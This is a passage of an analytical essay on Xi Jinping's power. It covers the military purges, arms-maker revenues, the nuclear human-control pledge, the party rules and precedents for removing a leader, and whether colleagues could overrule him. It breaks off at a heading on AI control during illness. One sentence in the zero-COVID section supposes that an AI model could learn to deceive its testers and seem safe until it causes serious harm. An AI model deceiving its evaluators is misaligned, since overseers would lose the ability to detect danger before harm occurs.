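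Poor performance is the explanation with the least public evidence. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that US intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that didn't open properly. If the report was right, corruption had already made some weapons useless, and Xi would have had a military reason to act. But the official charges contain little about particular failures.

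Most likely, corruption made many officers vulnerable, and doubts about loyalty helped decide which of them were removed. If Xi fills the commission with experienced commanders in 2027, that would suggest he mainly wanted a cleaner and more capable army. Keeping it very small or choosing mostly political officers would suggest he was more concerned about disloyalty.

### Fewer people to object

In 2022, Liu Zhenli could have told Xi at a commission meeting that a project Xi had praised, such as a company's software for identifying enemy ships in a crowded harbour, had failed in an exercise. Zhang Shengmin, the only other member left, has spent much of his career in political work and discipline, so he might notice a suspicious contract but would be less able to judge whether the software worked. Liu's deputy could still brief Xi, but knowing what happened to Liu might make him reluctant to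 report a failure.

Removing corrupt generals could improve the advice Xi gets, since a general who took money from a missile maker would have had a reason to defend a bad missile. That depends on who replaces them. For now, acting or unconfirmed officers seem to hold many senior jobs, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Such officers have little reason to argue with Xi about military AI.

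Officials who sign contracts have also become more cautious. Shanshan Mei, a political scientist at RAND, told The Wire China (2026) that corruption investigations were "making the entire bureaucracy more careful". This caution can prevent theft, but it can also delay useful projects because no official wants to be the last to approve them.

### Has buying slowed down?

The best available data are the revenues of the state arms makers. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, found that the combined arms revenue of China's eight largest producers fell by about 10 percent in 2024, to $88.3 billion, according to StratNews Global's *China*. Revenue for the world's top 100 arms companies rose by nearly 6 percent. Norinco's revenue fell the most, by 31 percent to $14 billion. Taipei Times (2025) reported that SIPRI attributed delays at Norinco and the rocket maker CASC to government reviews that followed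 the removal of corrupt managers.

Over a longer period, the results are more mixed. Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* summarised a study by the London think tank IISS that adjusted defence revenues for inflation. The table combines these figures with known cases against company leaders.

| Company | Main products | Change in defence revenue, 2021–2025 | A leader who fell |
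|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC | Aircraft | Up 18 percent | Tan Ruisong, former chairman |
| CSSC | Ships | Up 5 percent | Wen Gang, former chairman |
| Norinco | Land weapons | Down 10 percent | Liu Shiquan, former chairman |
| CASC | Rockets and missiles | Down 14 percent | Wu Yansheng, former chairman |
| CSGC | Vehicles and ammunition | Down 16 percent | Liu Weidong, deputy manager |

The purge brought down leaders at all five companies, but two of them grew, so the purge alone can't explain the differences among the companies. Those two may also have been finishing orders they received before the investigations started, since aircraft and ships take years to build.

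Lower prices are another reason to be careful with these figures. For years the army usually bought each major weapon from a single supplier and paid its costs plus 5 percent. The supplier earned 500,000 yuan on a missile that cost 10 million yuan to make, and 600,000 if it let the cost rise to 12 million. In 2019 the State Council and the CMC introduced new pricing rules, and the army began to use more tenders and competitive negotiation. If the army now pays 10 percent less per missile, the supplier's revenue from missiles falls by 10 percent even if it sells just as many. One Norinco subsidiary blamed the new pricing system for its lower income.

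Investigations have probably delayed some projects, especially in missiles and land weapons, but revenue data can't show how many. IISS expects the problem to pass as the purges end and spending under the new five-year plan rises. Its expectation that the purges will end looks optimistic after the October expulsions.

New equipment on display is even weaker evidence. Asia Society reported that Chinese exhibits at an arms fair in early 2026 featured stealth aircraft despite the falling revenues. Engineers began those designs long before the second wave of purges, so if a project stalled in 2024, its absence might not be noticed until the 2030s.

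None of these figures covers AI separately. Software contracts are smaller than missile contracts and can go to private companies, so the purge may have slowed AI buying less. It could also have helped new suppliers by removing officials who favoured the old ones. But AI projects need officers to share data across departments and admit when a system fails, and both have become riskier. No good public evidence shows which effect is larger.

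### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This remains China's clearest commitment on military AI. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China declined to endorse a broader document on military AI that about 60 countries supported.

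The Lima statement is a political promise, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could let AI search satellite data for missile launches, recommend targets or guide a missile in flight without breaking the promise. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary claimed there was a wider understanding on military decisions, but no published text supports this.

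A person can also be in control on paper while depending almost entirely on a machine. Suppose an early-warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 percent

The leader would need time and good advice to recognise that the alarm was probably false. A missile from the United States would take about 30 minutes to reach China, and the Pentagon says China is building the ability to launch a counterstrike before the first warhead lands. Xi could approve such a strike in a few minutes by following a recommendation on a screen, and a human would still have made the decision.

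According to Chinese military writings, only the top leadership, acting through the CMC, can order the launch of nuclear weapons. With five seats empty, Xi would have only one other member to consult, and he wouldn't need that member's consent. China has not said who could give the order if Xi were ill or out of reach.

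## The rules for removing a party leader, and three removals

The Communist Party has almost no rules for dismissing a general secretary, though it has detailed rules for expelling generals in the military. Three party leaders have been forced out of the top post since Mao's death: Hua Guofeng in 1980 and 1981, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Each time, Deng Xiaoping and a few other veterans made the decision, and the Central Committee approved it afterwards.

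### What the constitution provides

The party constitution, in the English text from China Daily (2023), covers elections and discipline in these articles:

| Question | Rule | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the general secretary? | The Central Committee at a plenum, from the members of the Standing Committee | 23 |
| Who calls a plenum? | The Politburo, at least once a year | 22 |
| Who calls a Politburo meeting? | The general secretary | 23 |
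| Can a party congress meet early? | Yes, if the Central Committee thinks it necessary or more than a third of provincial party organisations ask | 19 |
| Who can strip a Central Committee member of a party post, or expel him? | A plenum, by a two-thirds majority; between plenums the Politburo can act first and seek confirmation later | 42 |
| What if he has committed a serious crime? | The Politburo decides on his expulsion | 42 |
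| Can a leader hold a post for life? | No, the party can transfer any leading official or relieve him of his post | 38 |

The general secretary is a member of the Central Committee, so Article 42 applies to him too. On paper, a majority of the Politburo could remove him from his post immediately, subject to confirmation at the next plenum. The Politburo handled Zhang Youxia's expulsion this way in 2026.

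But Article 42 is about punishing misconduct, so it doesn't fit a leader whose colleagues merely think he is wrong or too old. Article 38 would fit him better, but it doesn't specify who may relieve a general secretary of his post or how many votes that would take. The constitution has no vote of no confidence. Members of a plenum could use the text to argue that a body with the power to elect a leader can also replace him by an ordinary majority, and opponents could use it to argue that this is a disguised punishment and needs two-thirds.

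Even if most of the Politburo wanted a new general secretary, it might also have trouble getting the meeting to happen. The Politburo can call a plenum, but only the general secretary is responsible for convening the Politburo, and the constitution names no deputy who could do it if he refused. The provinces could ask for an early congress, but the article permits one in that case without requiring it. Their party secretaries would also have to sign a request against the head of the system that appoints them.

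Article 46 similarly doesn't provide for an investigation of the general secretary. A discipline commission that suspects a member of the standing committee at its own level must pass the case to the commission one level up, and the central commission has none above it. Article 23 also treats the Central Military Commission separately, so a plenum that dismissed him as general secretary without also removing him as the commission's chairman would leave him in command of the army.

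### Customs outside the text

The party has filled these gaps with customs, and the most important is the enlarged meeting. An enlarged Politburo meeting consists of the Politburo and whoever the organisers invite. The constitution doesn't mention such meetings, so it has no rule on whether the guests may vote. According to Country Studies' *Central Committee and Political Bureau*, informal and enlarged meetings often settled key policies, which a plenum then confirmed.

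The most important guests in the 1980s were the party elders, veterans of the revolution whose influence came more from their war records and old friendships than from any office. Deng was the most powerful of them, and Chen Yun, an economic planner, probably came second. In 1982 the party created a Central Advisory Commission for semi-retired leaders. Its members could attend plenums, and its senior members could attend Politburo meetings, but the constitution of the time gave them no vote at either. The party abolished the commission in 1992.

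A third custom is resignation. A leader under pressure criticises himself and offers to go, and his colleagues accept. This avoids an open power struggle. It also avoids the two-thirds vote, because nobody is formally punishing him.

### Hua Guofeng, 1980–81

After Mao died in September 1976, Hua, his chosen successor, led the party, the government and the army. Deng, whom Mao had purged for the last time that spring, returned to work in July 1977 as one of Hua's deputies. Within four years he had replaced Hua as the country's real leader.

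The usual explanation is that Hua clung to Mao's policies and lost the support of moderates. The political scientist Lowell Dittmer described this in 2011 as the scholarly consensus. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), Torigian rejects most of it. He finds that Hua and Deng agreed on nearly all the main economic and political questions, that Hua helped to bring purged officials back, and that Hua was much more willing than Deng to share power. If Torigian is right, Deng won because veterans respected him more and because the army regarded him as its commander.

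Deng could not have won in the Standing Committee. In late 1978 it had five members, two of them loyal to Hua and a third friendly to him. The pressure came from a larger gathering, a work conference that November, where veterans departed from the agenda, demanded justice for victims of the Cultural Revolution and criticised Wang Dongxing, a party vice-chairman and an ally of Hua. Normally only the party chairman could attack a vice-chairman by name. The plenum that followed put Chen Yun on the Standing Committee. Wang and several others lost their Politburo seats in February 1980, and in September Zhao Ziyang replaced Hua as premier.

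Hua's position in the army was weak from the start. On 1 August 1977, less than a month after Deng's return, an audience at an army celebration rose and applauded wildly when a giant portrait of Deng appeared on stage. Hua chaired the Central Military Commission, but its papers went to Deng first. In April 1978 the navy prepared 120 ships and 80 aircraft for Hua to inspect, but the inspection never took place. An official biography of a general close to Deng claims that the navy's political commissar had gone behind Deng's back. Hua said 20 years later that he had not had time to go. The Chinese historian Han Gang thinks this episode and two other military disputes that spring turned Deng against Hua.

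Hua had at least one chance to fight back. Two people told Torigian that in early June 1980 Marshal Ye Jianying asked Hua whether they should deal with Deng as they had with the Gang of Four, the radical group around Mao's widow that they had arrested in 1976. Hua declined, and later explained that another struggle inside the party would have made ordinary people suffer.

Deng also used the party's official history against Hua. That autumn more than 4,000 senior officials discussed a draft resolution on the party's past. Deng had approved a new section that criticised Hua, without taking it to the Standing Committee. When Hua objected, the leaders agreed to include it only if the officials thought it necessary. One of Deng's allies then gave two speeches listing Hua's errors, which made it fairly obvious that the officials were expected to support including the section.

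The Politburo decided Hua's fate in a series of meetings that ended on 5 December 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hua sidelined after losing fight for rank*, written that month, placed the meeting a few weeks earlier, but the December date matches the party's records. The newspaper reported that Hua had support from one Politburo member, two provincial secretaries and three men who had already lost their Politburo seats, including Wang Dongxing. So not all the guests at this enlarged meeting were on Deng's side. It is unclear whether any guests voted.

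Hu Yaobang took over the party chairman's work and Deng the military chairman's, both without the titles. The constitution of the time required one person to hold both chairmanships, so, as the Monitor noted, Deng held the army post in fact but not in law. At a plenum on 27–29 June 1981, the Central Committee demoted Hua and made the new arrangements official. The Communist Party of China's *Communique of the Sixth Plenary Session of the Eleventh Central Committee* (1981) records 195 full members, 114 alternates and 53 non-voting participants. It also lists Hua among the seven leaders who presided over the session.

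The same plenum adopted the resolution on history. Deng and Hu Yaobang had led the drafting, according to an editors' note in *Remarks On Successive Drafts* (Deng 1981), so the two men who took Hua's posts also supervised the official verdict on him. Hua became the most junior vice-chairman. He left the Politburo in 1982 but stayed on the Central Committee until 2002.

### Hu Yaobang, January 1987

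Hu Yaobang, Deng's protégé, became general secretary when the party abolished the chairmanship in 1982. The best contemporary outside account of his fall is the CIA's *Key Questions in the Fall of China's Hu Yaobang* (1987). The agency warned that many of its answers were speculative and that its information, much of it from press leaks, tended to favour the reformers.

Hu had annoyed many powerful people. He promoted his own followers, pursued the children of senior officials for corruption and told a Hong Kong journalist that there wasn't much to do in the army. The CIA thought his worst mistake was pressing Deng, then 82, to retire. According to two accounts it cited, Deng had decided by November 1986 to replace Hu at the next party congress, in October 1987.

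Deng had wanted Hu to succeed him as chairman of the Central Military Commission, but military elders refused to accept him, and an enlarged meeting of the commission in December 1986 again failed to approve him. The CIA concluded from this that the army could probably block a successor it strongly disliked, though it could not impose one.

Student demonstrations for democracy broke out the same month. On 30 December Deng blamed them on Hu's failure to oppose "bourgeois liberalization", the party's term for Western political ideas, according to the 8964 Museum, an online archive about the 1989 protests. At his home on 4 January, Deng showed a group of elders and leaders Hu's letter of resignation and told them to accept it. Zhao Ziyang, who was there, describes the meeting in his posthumous memoir, *Prisoner of the State* (2009). Bo Yibo, another elder, then chaired several days of criticism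 sessions.

An enlarged Politburo meeting made the formal decision on 16 January. The CIA repeats a report that the ordinary Politburo had first voted 11 to 9 against Hu, and that Deng, wanting a bigger majority, then called a larger meeting and filled it with supporters. The report is plausible but unproven, and its source's name is still secret. The Politburo had 20 full members at the time, so this count is possible only if all of them attended and voted, including Hu himself and some very frail old men. The US embassy had heard a vaguer version in which Deng could not get a decisive vote.

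It is better established that most of the people at the meeting of 16 January were not full members of the Politburo. The official communique listed 18 full members, two alternates, four officials from the party's Secretariat, 17 senior members of the Central Advisory Commission and two from the discipline commission. Country Studies' *The Third Wave of Reform, Beginning in 1986* calls the decision unanimous, as the communique did. But a unanimous decision by this larger group doesn't reveal much about how the 18 would have voted on their own.

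The meeting accepted Hu's resignation and elected Zhao acting general secretary, a title that the constitution doesn't contain. The Politburo exercises the Central Committee's powers between plenums, so it could arguably have made these decisions itself. That argument is harder to apply to a meeting in which most of the participants weren't Politburo members.

The communique promised to submit the decision to the next plenum, which confirmed it on 20 October 1987, nine months later. Hu kept his seat on the Standing Committee in the meantime, and the new Central Committee elected him to the Politburo that November. A party document listed six errors by Hu, including undermining collective leadership.

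### Zhao Ziyang, May and June 1989

Zhao became full general secretary in November 1987. Deng left the Standing Committee and the Central Committee at the same time, but he kept the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission. The party constitution had reserved that post for a Standing Committee member, so the party congress amended it. The new Central Committee also passed a secret resolution that the leaders would refer the most important questions to Deng.

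Zhao revealed this resolution on 16 May 1989, in a televised meeting with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Thousands of students were then on hunger strike in Tiananmen Square, after protests that began with mourning for Hu Yaobang. Zhao may have wanted only to explain why Gorbachev was also meeting Deng, but Deng's family and many officials thought he was trying to blame Deng for the crisis.

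The next day Zhao asked to see Deng alone, but when he arrived at Deng's house, he found that Deng had called the entire Standing Committee. By Zhao's account, he and Hu Qili opposed martial law, Premier Li Peng and Yao Yilin wanted it, and Qiao Shi took no clear side, so neither side had a majority. Zhao insists there was no formal vote, contrary to later rumours. Deng, who was not a member of the committee, decided in favour of martial law.

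Zhao refused to carry out the decision. He wrote a letter of resignation, withdrew it and took sick leave, and he was absent when Li Peng announced the decision to officials on the night of 19 May. Within days Deng and the other elders agreed to replace him with Jiang Zemin, the party secretary of Shanghai. *The Tiananmen Papers* (2001), a collection of what its editors present as leaked internal documents, dates the elders' choice of Jiang to 27 May. Scholars disagree about how far to trust the collection, but its account is consistent with the plenum a month later, which replaced Zhao with Jiang.

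Zhao was first vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and formally second in the chain of command, but the troops took their orders from Deng and from Yang Shangkun, the other vice-chairman. Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead his soldiers into Beijing, and a military court later sent him to prison. Other commanders obeyed, and on the night of 3–4 June the army shot its way to the square and killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

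Some of Zhao's sympathisers tried to use the state's rules instead of the party's. Hu Jiwei, a former editor of the People's Daily, helped collect several dozen signatures calling for an emergency session of the legislature's standing committee, which had the legal power to cancel martial law. Its chairman, Wan Li, was travelling in North America. The leadership had his plane land in Shanghai. He stayed there for several days and endorsed martial law in writing on 27 May. The session did not take place until the end of June, too late to matter.

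The party took formal action against Zhao only after the killings. At an enlarged Politburo meeting on 19–21 June, Li Peng accused him of supporting the turmoil and splitting the party. Zhao attended and rejected both charges. He recalled that elders without a Politburo seat took part in the vote, which the constitution gave them no right to do. Zhao was on the losing side, and the party has published no record of the vote to check his account against.

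A plenum on 23–24 June then took away all his posts, including his seat on the Central Committee, and elected Jiang. Zhao remained a party member and spent most of the rest of his life under house arrest. He died in January 2005.

### The three cases compared

| | Hua Guofeng | Hu Yaobang | Zhao Ziyang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who began it | Deng | Deng, with other elders | Deng and other elders |
| Deng's formal rank at the time | Party vice-chairman | Standing Committee member and military chairman | Military chairman only |
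| Where the leaders decided | Politburo meetings, November–December 1980 | Deng's home, then an enlarged Politburo meeting, 16 January 1987 | Elders' talks in May, then an enlarged Politburo meeting, 19–21 June 1989 |
| Who was entitled to vote | Politburo members | Politburo members, who were fewer than the other participants | Politburo members, though elders reportedly voted too |
| The army's position | Looked to Deng | Had refused Hu as its chairman | Obeyed Deng, with a few exceptions |
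| Central Committee's approval | 29 June 1981 | 20 October 1987 | 24 June 1989 |
| Time from losing power to approval | Almost seven months | Nine months | About five weeks |
| What happened to him | Gradual demotion | Kept a Politburo seat | House arrest |

In all three cases Deng was formally junior to the man he removed, and his rank became a worse guide to his power over time. By 1989 he had no seat on the Central Committee, yet he could summon the Standing Committee to his house. The three leaders had less power than their rank suggested. The CIA observed that Hu had spent years placing supporters throughout the party but had few strong ties to the people at the very top, some of whom no longer held important office.

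The party's treatment of a removed leader depended largely on how much he resisted. Hua and Hu resigned and kept some of their status. Zhao would not admit to the charges and lost everything except his party membership.

### Did the rules decide the outcome?

Each leader lost his power before a plenum voted, and people without a vote influenced the outcome, which suggests that the formal rules did not decide these cases. The successors were already at work before the Central Committee met, and there is no sign that it seriously considered reversing any of the decisions. In Hu's case, if the report of an 11–9 vote is accurate, Deng had the majority he needed under the rules but thought it wasn't enough.

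Torigian argues that communist party rules are too ambiguous to settle a leadership contest and that no neutral body enforces them, so the outcome depends on prestige, which body gets to decide, and who controls the soldiers. He calls the result a "knife fight with weird rules". Victor Shih, reviewing the book, summarised it as finding that prestige and control of the coercive agencies determined who won.

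The winners still went to a lot of trouble over formalities. They were experienced men with little to gain from an empty ceremony, so they probably thought the formalities mattered. Deng was already doing the job of military chairman, but he waited almost seven months for the title. The leaders who removed Hu announced at once that a plenum would have to confirm his removal. Zhao remembered that Chen Yun insisted on proper procedure at the meeting in Deng's home, apparently because he feared that party members would otherwise question the result.

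They also knew of a case in which a Central Committee had overturned its leaders' decision. In 1957 most of the Soviet party's ruling Presidium voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev. He demanded a full meeting of the Central Committee, and the defence minister flew its members to Moscow in military aircraft. The committee kept Khrushchev and removed his opponents.

Torigian shows that this example worried the Chinese leaders in 1976, when they were planning to remove the Gang of Four. Hua's side had at least six of the 13 Politburo members in Beijing, against the Gang's four. But the Gang could have appealed to the Central Committee. Chen Yun went through its membership list and concluded that Hua's side was not guaranteed to win there. One of the plotters asked another whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. The plotters decided to arrest the four and hold the meetings afterwards.

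This makes the Central Committee's record of approval less informative than it looks. Plotters choose when a plenum meets and will avoid one they might lose, so even a committee that could refuse a removal could still approve every one put to it. The CIA thought Deng moved against Hu in January, not October, because he feared that Hu would rally his many supporters before the party congress. If so, the formal rules affected when Hu fell, even though they didn't prevent it.

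The rules probably had more effect on when and where Deng acted, and how gently he treated those who gave in, than on who won. Hua, Hu and Zhao each had a formal position from which to appeal to the Central Committee, as Khrushchev had done, but Khrushchev's appeal worked because the defence minister supported him. In China the army followed Deng each time. Xi commands the army himself, so these cases are a poor guide to how anyone might remove him.

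## Whether anyone could overrule Xi

Officials can restrain Xi and have probably done so several times, but no one is known to have overruled him on an important question since he took power in 2012. Removing him looks very unlikely while he is healthy, though outsiders would probably get little warning of an attempt.

The best-reported case of restraint concerns a property tax that Xi publicly backed in 2021. Lingling Wei reported in the Wall Street Journal that October that officials had planned to test it in about 30 cities, but cut the number to about ten after widespread objections inside the party. The legislature authorised the trials the same month. In March 2022, as the housing market sank, the finance ministry announced that conditions weren't right to expand them that year. Nobody reversed Xi's decision, and he could have insisted. His officials reduced and delayed the plan, and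 then the falling housing market made it unattractive.

### The argument that nobody can overrule him

The argument has four premises:

1. No serving or retired leader outranks Xi.
2. Xi controls the agenda, the army, the discipline inspectors and the leaders' guards.
3. Potential rivals can't safely plan together.
4. No rule lets any body reverse him.

If all four are true, it is hard to see who could overrule him.

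There is strong evidence that party elders could not overrule Xi. Torigian attributes much of Deng Xiaoping's power over three party leaders to his prestige from the revolution, and no retired leader today has a comparable record. Jiang Zemin died in November 2022, and Hu Jintao has had no visible influence since attendants led him out of the closing session of that year's party congress. In May 2022 the party told retired officials not to criticise central policy.

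But an elder's influence can be invisible until he uses it. Katsuji Nakazawa reported in Nikkei Asia in September 2023 that a group of elders had rebuked Xi that summer over the country's direction. He did not name his sources, and no clear reversal of policy followed. Even if his report is accurate, the elders criticized Xi but did not overrule him.

Xi's control of the agenda and the army is well documented, and the party's rules give its discipline inspectors no way to investigate him. The Central Guard Bureau, which protects the top leaders, gets less attention. It belongs to the party's General Office, which Cai Qi heads. Its soldiers arrested the Gang of Four in 1976, so any plotter would need to win them over or get past them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten them from "established"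 ones whose allies no longer can. Xi fits the second description well.

The main objection is that Xi controls these organisations through other people, who can change sides. Nikita Khrushchev also led both his party and his government, and had loyal appointees everywhere. William Taubman's 2003 biography describes how, in October 1964, his colleagues called him back to Moscow from a holiday on the Black Sea. The head of the KGB had joined the plot and replaced his guards. The party's Presidium told him to go, and the Central Committee accepted his resignation the next day. Xi has been much more careful than Khrushchev, but he can't personally check the loyalty of every guard.

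Planning together is probably the biggest problem for Xi's rivals, because a plotter who approached even one wrong person could lose everything. The Politburo has 22 members after three expulsions and one promotion, so a plotter would have to win over 11 colleagues to reach a majority of 12. If each colleague had a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all 11 would keep it is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent. At 95 percent each, it rises to 57 percent.

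Xi's choice of colleagues makes him harder to overrule. According to an article in *China Leadership Monitor*, he has an inner circle he has known for decades and a larger group of later appointees he regards as largely disposable. Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) argues that Mao, late in life, surrounded himself with people too compromised or inexperienced to threaten him. If Xi has done something similar, few of his colleagues have enough followers of their own to be worth joining in a challenge to him.

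However, a purge gives its possible victims a shared interest in stopping it. The Diplomat magazine argued that Xi had made many enemies and that a challenge might be coming, according to IANS's *Empty seats cast shadow over Chinese Communist Party's plenum* (2026). After communism fell in eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran explained why such challenges can be surprising. People who hide their opinions don't know how many others agree with them, so a small event can suddenly bring them into the open. Cai Xia, a former Central Party School professor now in exile, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that discontent with Xi was widespread among the party elite, but she thought it would probably take a humiliating military defeat to bring him down.

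Ling Li's analysis of the 2020 regulations shows that a majority of the Standing Committee could formally outvote Xi, but only if he lets the question come to a vote. In *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), Joseph Fewsmith doubts that formal rules have ever constrained China's top leaders much. In his view, a better rule wouldn't help Xi's opponents unless they already had the strength to enforce it.

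The argument therefore works best as a weaker claim, that nobody can currently overrule Xi through normal procedures if he wants to prevent it. His ability to prevent it depends more on his colleagues' fear and his guards' loyalty than on any rule, and both could change quickly in a crisis.

### Who ended zero-COVID?

Zero-COVID is the hardest case for the view that nobody can overrule Xi, because he had identified himself with the policy and China abandoned it within weeks. In May 2022 a Standing Committee meeting under Xi had told officials to fight anyone who doubted or denied the policy. The retreat went like this:

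- **10 November 2022:** The Standing Committee, with Xi presiding, approved 20 changes, including shorter quarantines, but kept the overall goal.
- **25–27 November:** Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, which had been under lockdown for months. Some protesters called on Xi to resign.
- **7 December:** The government ended most compulsory testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home.
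- **8 January 2023:** China stopped quarantining people who arrived from abroad.

The protests can't fully explain the change, because the first easing came in November, two weeks before the largest of them. But that easing was meant to save the policy, and the protests probably made leaders give the policy up sooner.

The virus was also escaping control. Kathy Leung and colleagues estimated in Nature Medicine that about three-quarters of Beijing's people had caught it by 22 December, which would be hard to explain unless it was already spreading widely before the rules changed. Local governments were short of money for tests and quarantine centres too. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the two months after the reopening. A government that had chosen its own date would probably have vaccinated more old people and stocked more medicine first.

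Li Qiang may have restrained Xi as well. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Li, then about to become premier, had sped up the reopening and resisted pressure from Xi to slow it down. The sources were unnamed, and people close to a new premier had reason to credit him with a popular decision. If the report is right, this is the closest a colleague is known to have come to overruling Xi. But Xi could still have ordered Li to stop, and he evidently tolerated Li's resistance, since Li still became premier.

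Most likely, the virus made the policy impossible to enforce, the protests gave Xi more to lose by continuing it, and Li used his delegated authority to move faster than Xi preferred. Xi was restrained, mostly by events, but that might not happen with a dangerous AI system. Full hospitals are hard to hide from a leader, while a model that has learned to deceive its testers might appear safe until it causes serious harm.

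### The rumours of 2025

In mid-2025 many commentators outside China claimed Xi was losing power. Gregory Slayton, a former American diplomat, wrote in the New York Post that Xi would not remain leader for long. Others thought Zhang Youxia, the senior general, now controlled the army and that party elders were preparing a successor, perhaps the retired leader Wang Yang.

These commentators had some evidence. Xi was out of public view for about two weeks from late May, and in July he skipped the BRICS summit for the first time. Two military leaders widely seen as his allies, Miao Hua and He Weidong, had fallen from power or disappeared. The Politburo also reviewed new rules for the central commissions. But each fact had other explanations. For example, Xi could have been on holiday when he was out of view, and he may have skipped the summit because he had already met Brazil's president twice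 in less than a year.

The rumours made predictions that can now be checked:

| Claim in 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Xi would lose his main posts at the October 2025 plenum | He kept all of them |
| Zhang Youxia had taken control of the army | Investigators moved against Zhang in January 2026, and the party expelled him in September |
| The purge of Xi's allies showed that his rivals were winning | The purge went on to hit officers from several networks, including Zhang |
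| A successor was ready | The party had still named none by late 2026 |

After the 2025 plenum, Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle* quoted an analyst from the consultancy Cercius who thought it was still unclear whether Xi or Zhang Youxia had "the upper hand in the military". It also cited analysts who said Zhang Shengmin's promotion looked like a compromise between the two camps.

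Others correctly saw the same meeting as evidence of Xi's power. Chatham House's *China's leaders' meeting confirms Xi's authority* (2025) concluded that the scale of the reshuffle underlined his unchallenged position. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society argued that purges were a sign of Xi's strength, according to The Tribune's *Chinese Communist Party implements purge surge*.

Thomas was right that Xi can dismiss people, but the dismissals are weaker evidence of how safe he feels. A leader who trusted his generals would have less reason to remove so many of them. Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China told the BBC that the campaign would grow or shrink with Xi's sense of security, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*.

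Later events are strong evidence against the claim that Xi had lost power in 2025, but they don't rule out a serious struggle that he won. Zhang may have opposed him and lost, or may never have posed a threat.

### Could the Central Committee outvote him?

The Central Committee, which would have to approve any removal, held its fifth plenum from 26 to 29 October 2026. *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the official English text from Xinhua, put attendance at 162 full members and 117 alternates, who cannot vote.

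The party elected 205 full members in 2022, so 43 were missing, or about one in five. Citing The Diplomat, IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) counted 24 empty seats and nearly 20 other members who did not attend. The South China Morning Post also counted 24 vacancies and reported that the plenum filled ten of them, passing over five alternates who were next in line, according to UA.News' *China promotes 10 Central Committee members, bypassing five*.

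Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026), an AFP report, gave a much lower figure of eight vacancies before the meeting. Some counts may treat an expelled member's seat as filled until a plenum confirms the expulsion, which could explain the difference.

The other 19 or so stayed away for unknown reasons. Some are probably under investigation, and others may have been ill. Absence from a public event can be misleading. Hu Chunhua, once seen as a possible successor, missed an anniversary ceremony shortly before the plenum, which set off speculation about his fate. World Journal's *整理包／五中全會公布鍘34人 多個數據揭習近平集權* (2026) reported that he then appeared in television pictures of the plenum.

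Attendance had already been low a year earlier, when 168 full members took part. Chen (2026), a researcher at Singapore's East Asian Institute, found that 27 of the 37 absentees came from the military. Attendance including alternates fell from 364 in July 2024 to 315 in October 2025 and 279 in October 2026.

Article 42's two-thirds rule for punishing a member doesn't specify whether absent members count towards the total, so several thresholds are possible.

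| Who counts | Members | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats elected in 2022 | 205 | 103 | 137 |
| Seats left after 24 vacancies | 181 | 91 | 121 |
| Full members present in October 2026 | 162 | 82 | 108 |
| Members after ten promotions | 191 | 96 | 128 |

If only the 162 people present counted, opponents would have needed 108 votes in October to punish Xi, and 55 refusals would have saved him. If all 205 seats counted, they would have needed 137 votes, and 26 refusals would have saved him. On that reading, every empty seat has the same effect as a vote for Xi. The people he has purged are among those most likely to have voted against him.

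Overruling Xi on a policy would presumably take only a simple majority, which is 82 votes if only those present counted, or 103 if all 205 seats did. But opponents would first have to get their proposal before the meeting. The Politburo presided over the plenum, and Xi presented its work report and the draft resolution. There is no public sign that anyone tried to put a rival proposal to a vote.

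The plenum adopted a resolution on "persevering with full and rigorous Party self-governance", which mainly means stricter discipline and a continued campaign against corruption. The Chinese text of the communiqué calls for better debate inside the party, strict decision-making rules for leadership groups and tighter rules on how the person in charge uses his power. As written, these limits could apply to Xi, but they are almost certainly meant for officials below him, because the communiqué also demands centralised leadership by the party centre and introduces a new "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building".

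AFP noted that the communiqué did not call Xi the "People's Leader", a grander title that some observers had expected. His colleagues may have resisted it, but he may equally be saving it for the next congress or may not want it.

The Central Committee decided to hold the party's 21st congress in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Analysts widely expect Xi to get another five years, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. The congress is the most obvious chance to replace him, but he will have a great deal of influence over who joins the new Central Committee.

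### Who would control AI if Xi fell ill?

Xi is 73 and has no recognised successor. Deng Yuwen doubts that one will emerge before the congress, according to Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*. Officials born in the 1970s are beginning to take over as provincial governors, but none has a national post that would prepare him to lead the country. Some observers had seen Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary now under investigation, as a promising candidate. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum*, argues that Xi can neither neglect the succession nor tolerate an identifiable heir. Yang is an exiled dissident writing about dictators in general, but his argument fits Xi's behaviour so far.

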